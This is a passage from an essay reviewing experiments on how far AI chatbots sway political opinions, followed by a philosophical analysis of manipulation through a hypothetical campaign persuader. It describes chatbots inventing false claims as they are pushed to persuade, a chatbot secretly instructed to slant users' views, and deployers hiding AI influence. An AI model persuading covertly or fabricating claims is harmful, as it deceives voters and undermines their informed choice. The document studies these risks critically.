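The team used a web-searching model to check 466,769 of these claims, and it rated 81% as accurate. On a subset, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

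The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025). A plausible explanation, which Rand gives in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), is that a model pushed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts to invent them.

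### Candidates in three elections

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they have hardly considered. Hause Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Their chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election, and for the leading candidates in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based and to acknowledge participants' views, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

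About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans took part in an experiment with chatbots. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

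The American effects may have been smaller because nearly everyone already had an opinion about Trump. Consistent with this, the team found effects of ten points or more when it tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, about which far fewer people can have had settled views (Vargiu and Nai 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidate's personality. When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, despite identical instructions to stick to the facts. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the claims and found the same difference. Gordon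 Pennycook, another senior member of the team, links this to repeated findings that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. Whatever the cause, a campaign that asked its chatbot to be truthful could still mislead voters, and one side's voters could receive more falsehoods than the other's without anyone intending it.

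### The dispute over personalisation

Fung and Lessig expected Clogger to be powerful partly because it would write each message for a particular person. Experiments support this idea less than people usually assume. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and trained a reward model to choose replies using the same details. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point.

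Earlier and smaller studies mostly agree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages tailored to the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political microtargeting with language models in 2024, and other researchers count their result among several that found modest effects. Ben Tappin and colleagues got a more mixed result in 2023. Tailored messages clearly moved opinion on one immigration policy where untailored ones did not, but on universal basic income both kinds worked about equally well.

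The main evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025. People debated either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents had personal information about them. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than the human opponents, but it might have had some of that lead without the information. The Hackenburg experiments tested the effect of the information more directly by comparing the same models with and without it.

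The findings can be reconciled, because a gain of 0.43 points is so small that only a very large experiment could detect it, and smaller studies would often find nothing. Any chatbot also adapts to the user by answering what she has just said. The experiments therefore measure what a campaign gains by giving data about a voter to a chatbot that already responds to her. That gain seems to be small, at least for the kinds of data researchers have tried. A campaign might hold far richer records than a party affiliation and a few demographic details, and these results don't show how much those would add.

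### Chatbots against advertisements and expert humans

A ten-point shift in opinion is hard to interpret without knowing how far a human persuader could move the same people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. They measured changes in the percentage of people who supported a policy. A video advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition rate at state colleges by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with AI models raised it by 20.3. The chatbots also increased opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 percentage points. A technical fault had replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate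 its effect at 5.9 points.

These numbers may overstate how much persuasion would change votes in a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choices in real campaigns at less than one percentage point, yet a single advertisement moved 13.5% of people in this experiment. Paid participants watch the whole video, answer straight away and hear no reply from the other side, and opinions about college tuition are easier to change than votes. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the advertisement's is probably more reliable. It was 1.5 on immigration and about 2.3 on the minimum wage. Even this ratio slightly favors the chatbots, because a seven-turn conversation takes much more of a person's time than a one-minute video.

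In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared newer models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6%, Google's Gemini 3 14.7% and xAI's Grok 4 11.8%. The models were more effective when arguing for the liberal position than against it. But participants were always assigned to hear the side they opposed, so the difference may be due to the participants as much as to the models.

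Their results also give mixed evidence on whether chatbots persuade by supplying facts. The instruction to supply information, which had worked well in Britain, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. When the researchers rated the conversations, they found no clear connection between persuasion and the use of sources and numbers. The tactic most strongly connected with persuasion was urging people to act, for example by calling their representative. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the chatbots may have been more likely to urge action when someone was already being persuaded.

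*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 written conversations, most of them about British policy issues. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

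Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

Limiting the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed worked much better, and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The AI seems to have won mainly by saying much more in the same time, since its individual arguments were apparently no better than a good debater's.

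In the same experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Whether an AI persuader tells voters the truth may therefore depend almost entirely on whoever builds and instructs it.

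### From opinions to actions, and how long effects last

A vote is an action, and people do not always act on the opinions they give in surveys. A 2026 paper by Hackenburg and other colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* showed that chatbots can get people to sign real petitions and donate real money. They also warn that an AI's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do, and that conversations packed with information, which change opinions best, are less effective at getting people to act politically.

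Their contest with canvassers tested action more directly. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, which is a narrower use of facts than listing as many as possible. Giving away part of a bonus a minute after a chat is still easier than voting weeks later, and none of these experiments recorded how anyone voted.

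The effects fade considerably. About a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after a month in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, as did 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions in the 2025 British study. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team again asked participants in their contests for their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

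A small part of the effect seems to last, so people were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But an election depends on the opinions voters hold on polling day. A campaign could hold its conversations in the last few days or repeat them, whereas the long-term figures come from people who went back to their ordinary lives after the experiment.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

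All of these experiments had people talk to a chatbot meant to persuade them, but outside experiments people mostly use chatbots for other things. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed, but they might miss a subtler version. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot to test what effect a subtler version could have.

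The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and signed up 4,423 of them. For four weeks, participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and researching economic data, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group of 1,106 kept using the ordinary chatbot. Another group of 1,422 used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. It was told to argue in only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally, for instance in a discussion of jobs or taxes. The remaining 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic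 income.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of the questions as a ballot proposal and estimated that the stealth chatbot would change the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the 0.034 effect is only just distinguishable from zero.

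Much of the problem was getting the message to people. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then gave all participants a daily economic news story and suggested conversation topics, which raised the figure to 60%. The rest never encountered the message, even though the researchers had chosen a subject that touches on many everyday conversations and were paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

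The message also had little effect on the people who received it, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for those it never reached. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but their opinions changed no more. One likely reason is that the chatbot could say so little about basic income. The sentences that named it totaled about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

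Another part of the study suggests that the subject of the conversation matters more than secrecy. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some, the chatbot had instructions to present social media favourably, and for others it gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the later stealth effect, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a slanted chatbot can have a sizeable effect on people who are already discussing the subject. In an election, these would be the voters who ask a chatbot about the candidates.

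The stealth group was more likely than people with the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. These differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, and the group did not trust the chatbot less or use it less during the eight weeks. But the researchers had deliberately kept the instruction mild, and a more insistent chatbot would presumably be easier to notice.

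In a 2026 paper, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison found that language models persuade people less when those people think the models are politically biased. Reed Orchinik and David Rand, also in 2026, reported that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against political persuasion by AI. Knowing that a chatbot is a chatbot seems to protect voters less than suspecting that it has an agenda. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. In a related study that Waldron describes, a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories even though they thought it was a human expert.

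The field experiment could overstate or understate how much a chatbot would sway voters in an election. Velez and colleagues tested one little-discussed policy, on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and did not test a candidate. They would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. But they changed only the chatbot's written instructions, whereas Hackenburg's team had trained models to persuade. The participants had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand and knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information. The sample leaned Democratic and was more politically engaged than voters in general. Because the initial effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

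### How often people discuss elections with chatbots

If slanted answers work mainly on people who raise the subject themselves, it matters how many people do. NPR reported in October 2026 that people were asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the US midterm elections. The available counts suggest that such requests are a tiny share of chatbot use. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026. Velez and colleagues report that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Conversations about politics, public policy or social issues of any kind made up about 5.75%.

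On the researchers' own platform, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations (0.74%) in August and September concerned the midterms. That is about one for every two participants over eight weeks, though some participants probably had several and most had none. The figures predate the campaign's final stretch, when interest usually rises. Even a small share of conversations can involve many people, because hundreds of millions use chatbots every week. But Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their minds tend to be the hardest to change.

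Clogger could message voters first instead of waiting for them to bring up the election. American campaigns already send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. It is unclear how many people would reply, or for how long. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers acknowledge that it would be hard to get people to have such conversations outside a paid survey.

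## Whether AI persuasion is manipulation

The same AI persuader could manipulate a voter in one conversation and not in the next, so the accounts of manipulation have to be applied to particular conversations. Suppose Nadia, a part-time nurse, is undecided in the Clogger election, where the campaign with the persuader supports Hale against Moss. Nadia's mother is waiting for a hip operation, and Nadia relies on a childcare subsidy that Hale would cut to pay for more surgery. Each of these four conversations ends with Nadia deciding to vote for Hale.

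In the balanced conversation, Nadia uses a chatbot on Hale's website that is labeled as an AI system working for the campaign. She asks about hospitals. The chatbot describes both candidates' plans accurately, gives the best case for each, mentions the childcare cut, and then argues that Hale's plan is still better.

In the one-sided conversation, the campaign has given the same chatbot a file on Nadia that covers her mother's operation and her childcare payments. The chatbot accurately tells her how many more hip operations Hale would fund and how much waiting times rose while Moss was health minister, but it never mentions the childcare cut.

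In the invented-facts conversation, the chatbot combines accurate figures with a false claim that Moss once voted to close the maternity ward where Nadia works. Nobody at the campaign asked for this claim or knows about it.

Nadia asks the general-purpose assistant on her phone how to cut her heating bill. It compares tariffs sensibly, then adds that Hale's energy plan would save a home like hers about $15 a month. The figure is right, but the company that runs the assistant has secretly instructed it to favour Hale.

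### Where the accounts disagree

The balanced conversation looks like plain rational persuasion, but it can still count as manipulation under the indifference account, which Klenk (2024) applies to AI in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. On this account, whether a campaign manipulates voters depends on why it chose its method. Suppose the campaign tried hundreds of scripts and found that nurses trust a chatbot that admits its own side's faults. The campaign then uses balance only because balance wins votes, so on a strict reading it manipulates Nadia, even though she heard everything she needed. The account has the same problem with a Candidate Green who hides nothing. Klenk concedes a related risk that all generative AI systems will count as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

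The one-sided conversation leaves out the bad news, as most campaign leaflets do, but it differs from them because the campaign has a file on the voter. A leaflet for a million homes cannot cover whatever matters to each reader, so it may omit childcare only for lack of space. A campaign that holds Nadia's childcare records can hardly say that it thought the cut irrelevant to her, and on Noggle's account, withholding what one thinks relevant is manipulative. In the experiments, personal data added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness, but a campaign that has such data cannot use this excuse.

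*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts strategic omission and technically true but misleading output as deception if the listener ends up believing something false. If Nadia now thinks Hale's programme would cost her nothing, the campaign has deceived her without making a false statement.

The household-bills conversation is the clearest case of hidden influence. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) uses Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for this sort of influence, which people readily tolerate because it is part of ordinary suggestions and defaults. The conversation fits the bypassing account less well, since Nadia can weigh a saving of $15 as easily here as in a leaflet. But if she knew that the figure came from Hale's supporters, she would discount it and would probably ask what Moss's plan would save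 her.

| Account | Balanced | One-sided | Invented facts | Household bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or undercutting reason | No | Only if the omission keeps her from acting on her own reasons | Yes, if a false premise undercuts reasoning | Doubtful |
| Leading astray | No | Yes, if the campaign thinks the cut matters to her | Only if someone meant to mislead her | Yes, if the company wants her to think the assistant neutral |
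| Hidden influence | No | Partly, since she does not know about the file | Yes, unless the account requires intent | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if balance is merely a tactic | Yes, if the campaign picked the facts for their effect | Yes | Yes, if the company chose the method for its effect |
| Knowing use of flawed reasoning | No | Only if the cut would have changed her mind | Only if someone knows about the falsehoods | Only if she would otherwise have chosen Moss |

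### Falsehoods that nobody intended

Political deepfakes, AI-generated images or recordings of events that never happened, are an easier case. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's Republican primary campaign circulated fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, the government's chief medical adviser during the pandemic, whom many Republicans disliked. Whoever makes such an image knows the event never happened. If the campaign passes it off as genuine, all five accounts condemn it, at least where it changes the vote.

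Deepfakes don't seem to have decided elections so far. *Deepfakes and Democracy* reports that an analysis of attempts in several countries found little effect on the results, and suggests that politics already contains so much spin and lying that adding deepfakes makes little difference. It also warns that a fake can do damage even if nobody believes it, because viewers may go on associating the candidate with what they saw, which would be manipulation without deception.

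No person wrote the claim about the maternity ward knowing it was false. On the traditional definition, a deceiver intends to cause a belief he thinks is false, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs. Noggle's and Christiano's accounts of manipulation both seem to require a person who knows what is going on.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, try to describe manipulation without assuming that any designer intended it. They sort the possible definitions by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise its reward in training. A persuader that developers reward for moving people towards Hale therefore has an incentive to use whatever moves them. In the British experiments, making many factual claims worked best, but it also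 led to more false ones. The incentive in the invented-facts conversation may just be to make many claims, with the false ones as a by-product.

Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, without claiming that it has a mind. Under a definition by Hal Ashton that they discuss, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Clogger cannot observe votes because ballots are secret, so it could not intend to change a vote in this sense, but it could intend to change what people say about how they will vote. Another test is whether a system adapts when its influence works differently. Developers could test the persuader on people who look up every claim and on people who never check. If it stopped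 making false claims to the first group and resumed them with the second, it would be reasonable to say that it was using false claims to persuade.

Harm is the hardest feature to apply to elections. Deciding whether the persuader harmed Nadia requires comparing her with how she would have been without it, and Carroll and colleagues point out that choosing this baseline involves contested value judgements. Without the persuader, she might have seen no campaigning at all, or a month of Moss's advertisements. Whether she is worse off for voting for Hale is also roughly the question the election was held to decide.

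Perhaps the intention can lie with the people who deploy the system. Robin McKenna takes this view in a paper on persuasive AI. McKenna treats a chatbot as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television, and attributes the intentions to those who provide it. Carroll and colleagues also hold that designers remain responsible for their systems. Attributing the intention to deployers fits the household-bills conversation, where the company secretly chose to favour Hale. It fits the maternity ward less well, because the campaign intended only to win Nadia's vote, as every campaign does.

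Some philosophers think recklessness can be enough for manipulation. Klenk gives the example of a website owner who uses software that tests different page designs and automatically adopts whichever sells most. The winning design may trap customers in a subscription without the owner intending it, and Klenk still thinks the owner acts manipulatively. Marcia Baron similarly holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. A campaign that deploys an AI persuader after reading the published error rates knows that some voters will hear falsehoods, even if it can't say which ones. It can't claim ignorance for long, and if it leaves the system running because the results are good, it also seems to meet Christiano's knowledge requirement.

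*AI Deception* (2025) counts an output as deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs that lead people to act in the signaller's favour, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. It treats hallucination, a model's tendency to produce nonsense or unfounded statements, as a separate problem. An investigator with the persuader's records could apply this distinction. False claims that hurt Hale as often as Moss would look like hallucination, but if nearly all of them hurt Moss, the system was deceiving voters by this definition.

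### Comparing voters with their better-informed selves

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also judges AI statements by their effects. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move a person's choice away from the one she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has received all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think about it. He does not assume that she then reasons well. He wants conditions that researchers could roughly create, so that nobody has to decide which choice is correct.

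His definition of deception works the same way for beliefs. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 50% chance that Hale's plan would shorten her mother's wait, but would put it at 60% with full information. A message that raises her estimate to 65% is not deceptive, because it moves her closer to 60%. One that raises it to 90% is deceptive, even though it pushes her in the right direction and may contain no false statement.

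Tarsney's test explains the one-sided conversation well, counting it as manipulative if Nadia would have endorsed voting for Moss once she knew about the childcare cut. More strangely, it implies that if full information would have led her to Hale anyway, the invented vote deceived her about Moss but did not manipulate her choice, and the secret instruction in the household-bills conversation was harmless. Tarsney accepts that manipulation need not be covert, since people can be manipulated by advertisements they recognise as advertisements. But most people would object to the secret instruction without first asking how Nadia would have voted. Like Christiano's test, Tarsney's also has difficulty with undecided voters, who might endorse either candidate.

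To test a model this way, researchers would have to record people's opinions before and after they talk to the model, and again under something like semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reduces this work by borrowing the last measurement from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

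Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting systems, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, which was not instructed to persuade them, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in ratings with the average change in the original poll.

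Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the proposals about chatbots and those about American politics, but it did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models hardly differed in their effects. The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it essentially unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

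The result is mildly reassuring about ordinary chatbots, but it is weak evidence about Clogger. None of these models was trying to persuade anyone, and the proposals were policies, not candidates. The comparison also covers only the direction and size of average changes in opinion, so a chatbot that lied in support of every proposal that deliberators had come to favour would score well. Hewitt and colleagues caution that models may change minds in quite different ways from human discussion. They also say that developers should not train models to match the benchmark, and that a model might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll.

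Someone could still adapt the method to an election by running a deliberative poll on the two candidates during the campaign. If the deliberators moved towards Moss while the persuader's audience moved towards Hale, that would be evidence against the persuader. The organisers would have to work quickly because the benchmark depends on recent polls. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. The organisers would also have to agree on briefing materials, which both campaigns would fight over.

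### When the arguments are good

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) asks whether anything would be wrong with AI persuasion that used only genuine arguments, with no lies or malicious users. Philosophers have already raised doubts about argument between people. The force of an argument can be hard to separate from the power of the person making it, as when a manager argues with an employee. Mass campaigners may also care more about winning people over than about how they do it.

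McKenna thinks it isn't irrational to change one's mind because of a chatbot's good arguments. Listeners often have to trust the source of an argument because they can't check its factual claims, but people are often unreliable sources too. A chatbot's account of the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya would be worse than a very well-informed friend's but better than an ignorant friend's. Comparing a chatbot to a friend is fair if the chatbot has no agenda, but Hale's persuader is more like Hale's canvasser, and Nadia should trust it about as much as she would the canvasser.

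In the argument that gives the paper its title, McKenna says that human persuaders must at least appear to believe what they say, whereas a language model will argue for either side of most questions on request. McKenna compares such systems to the Sophists of ancient Greece, who taught rhetoric for money, and calls them "arguers for hire". The same is true of hired consultants, so the complaint is old, but McKenna thinks the quantity of arguments is new. People cannot think of every relevant argument themselves, so they rely on a "marketplace of arguments" to supply a fair sample from each side. A few companies with the resources to build persuasive AI could fill that marketplace with individually respectable arguments for their own conclusions.

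Nadia could therefore hear a hundred sound arguments for Hale and three for Moss, and reason well about all of them. The sample would mislead her even if no single conversation manipulated her. McKenna wrote when AI seemed about as persuasive as people, and doubted that it would ever be much better because people are wary of attempts to influence them. AI's later victories over champion debaters count against that prediction, but they fit the worry about quantity rather well, since the AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited how much it could write.

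McKenna also doubts that rules for acceptable AI persuasion would settle many disputes, because people will disagree about whether a given use meets them. Someone who distrusts a new vaccine will not regard a public health chatbot that promotes it as balanced. Likewise, Moss's supporters would probably see the balanced conversation as biased.

### Telling each voter something different

Campaigners have long talked to farmers about farming and to nurses about hospitals. If a persuader tells Nadia about hip operations and a shopkeeper about business taxes, and both statements are true, neither has an obvious complaint about what they heard. The problem is what the persuader leaves out. Suppose Hale would also cut rural bus services. By the same reasoning that applies to Nadia's childcare, the persuader should tell a villager who depends on the bus. It is less clear that the persuader must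 tell Nadia, who never takes a rural bus. But she might not want her mother's operation at the villager's expense, and if each voter hears only about her own interests, nobody has to consider anyone else's.

Private messages also go uncorrected. The newsletter *Believe Me* observes that everyone can see how a news organisation covers a subject, whereas AI could give each reader a different story. Moss can't answer a message that Moss's campaign never sees. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem in consumer law, where regulators traditionally ask how an advertisement would strike a reasonable person. That is hard to judge when a company has tailored the message to one customer at one moment, and the company may not be able to recover it later. So a campaign can do wrong by telling voters different things, even if each conversation is honest on its own. This wrongs the public and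 the opponent, who lose the chance to reply, and publishing the messages would do much to remedy it.

### Whether disclosure cures manipulation

If manipulation has to be hidden, telling people about it should end it. Carroll and colleagues come close to this view, arguing that someone who knows about an influence is persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she does not. The claim about coercion seems wrong, since a person can dislike an advertisement, know exactly how it is meant to influence her and still fall for it without being coerced.

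Klenk objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence. When an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh biscuits, buyers may know why and want the house anyway. Klenk also objects that this definition shifts the burden to victims, who must learn to spot manipulation, when regulators should be dealing with the manipulator.

Disclosure would help Nadia to different degrees in the four conversations. In the household-bills conversation, a notice that the company favours Hale would give her a reason to ask about Moss's plan, which she lacked. In the one-sided conversation, she already knows that the chatbot works for Hale and still does not learn about the childcare cut. Disclosure helps even less with the maternity ward claim, because knowing that a machine made a claim does not show that it is false. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that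 people who know or suspect that AI is involved are more critical of the arguments, but other researchers found that AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. Even if Nadia were more critical, she might have no quick way to check an old vote.

Tarsney therefore wants more than "bot or not" laws such as California's, which require a label on AI-generated content. He suggests that campaigns also disclose which model wrote a message, the prompt behind it and the full unedited output. Disclosing a prompt such as "do not mention childcare" would expose the one-sided conversation. But if the persuader's slant came from training, its prompt could be innocent, so people would also need test results for the model. Tarsney also proposes separate AI systems that add missing context to AI-generated statements. Such a system could have told Nadia about the childcare cut and found no record of Moss's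 vote, although voters would have to trust whoever trained it.

These rules would be hard to enforce. A text message may be too short to carry a hidden watermark with the model's name and prompt, so Tarsney prefers that AI companies keep records of what their models write. That works while campaigns use a few companies' models, but a campaign that runs a freely available model on its own computers would hold the only record.

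## The view that a fair procedure is enough

Suppose investigators obtained all of the persuader's conversations and found that, on all five accounts of manipulation, it had manipulated Nadia and many thousands of others. Someone could accept this and still think that Hale won legitimately, because the procedure was fair and the voters' complaint is only about how the campaign behaved.

### Who would judge the voters?

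The case for this view begins with disagreement. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) rejects the view but explains its appeal well, presenting a purely fair procedure as the last of several fallbacks. If everyone in a group agreed about what to do, they would simply do it. If they disagreed but all recognised the same experts, they would let the experts decide. Failing that, they might still agree on a sensible method, as when hikers who are unsure about crossing an island send a few scouts ahead. If that failed too, they would need a procedure that they could defend purely as fair. Voters choosing a president are usually in this last position, since Hale's and Moss's supporters disagree about what the country needs, whom to trust and how anyone could find out.

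Voters also disagree about what good reasoning is. Suppose Nadia's brother votes for Hale because most people at his church do. A critic might say that the brother hasn't thought about it. The brother might answer that a person who can't check the details should stand by his community. The philosopher Michael Hannon argues in *Why no vote is deplorable* (2020) that a voter like this need not be irrational. One vote almost never decides an election, so people have little to gain from accurate political beliefs and much to gain from beliefs that tie them to their friends.

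A test of voters' reasons would therefore need a judge, and other citizens could reject whoever got the job. Estlund would ask any proposed judge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Officials could also abuse the test, as they did in the American South, where they designed literacy tests that were nearly impossible to pass and generally exempted white voters from them. The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, expects that modern parties would abuse tests of political knowledge too. A party with a small, temporary majority could set a qualification that excluded its opponents' supporters, win more easily, and then adjust the test again.

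Under equal votes and free speech, we need no judge because we treat every adult as able to weigh what she hears, including lies. Hannon would give everyone a say, however little they know, because they all have to live with the result. So the result binds Moss's 4.9 million voters even if they think the other side's voters were fools, just as a Moss victory would have bound Hale's. Anyone who set it aside because people "really" preferred Moss would be claiming to know their minds better than they do. Estlund compares this to a friend who invites you to dinner only because he guesses you want an invitation, even though you asked him not to invite you. He may have guessed right, but he should have taken your word for it. Ordering a new vote would be less presumptuous than installing Moss, but someone would still have to decide that the voters' first answer didn't count.

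This argument works better against judging voters than against judging campaigns. A court could establish, without assessing any voter's reasons, that Moss never voted to close the maternity ward. Estlund requires a political justification to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude, for example, those of people who believe their race has a right to rule others. Perhaps no qualified point of view could object to a careful finding that a campaign lied. But the court would then have to decide whether the lie changed enough votes to matter, which would require examining voters' reasons.

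### Pure proceduralism and the coin toss

Pure proceduralism is the view that a decision's legitimacy depends only on the procedure that produced it, not on the quality of the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions. In one, a decision is legitimate if people's preferences were added up fairly, an idea behind Kenneth May's 1952 defence of majority rule. In the other, public discussion "under certain conditions" makes the result legitimate.

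Estlund's main objection is that tossing a coin is also fair, and much cheaper than an election. He argues that procedural fairness, strictly understood, means ignoring everything about the people involved. A coin toss does this completely, whereas majority rule takes account of how people vote. He thinks drawing one ballot at random would also be at least as fair as counting them all. In the Clogger election, this would have given Moss a 49% chance of becoming president. Almost nobody would choose a president by either method, so something about voting besides its fairness must matter.

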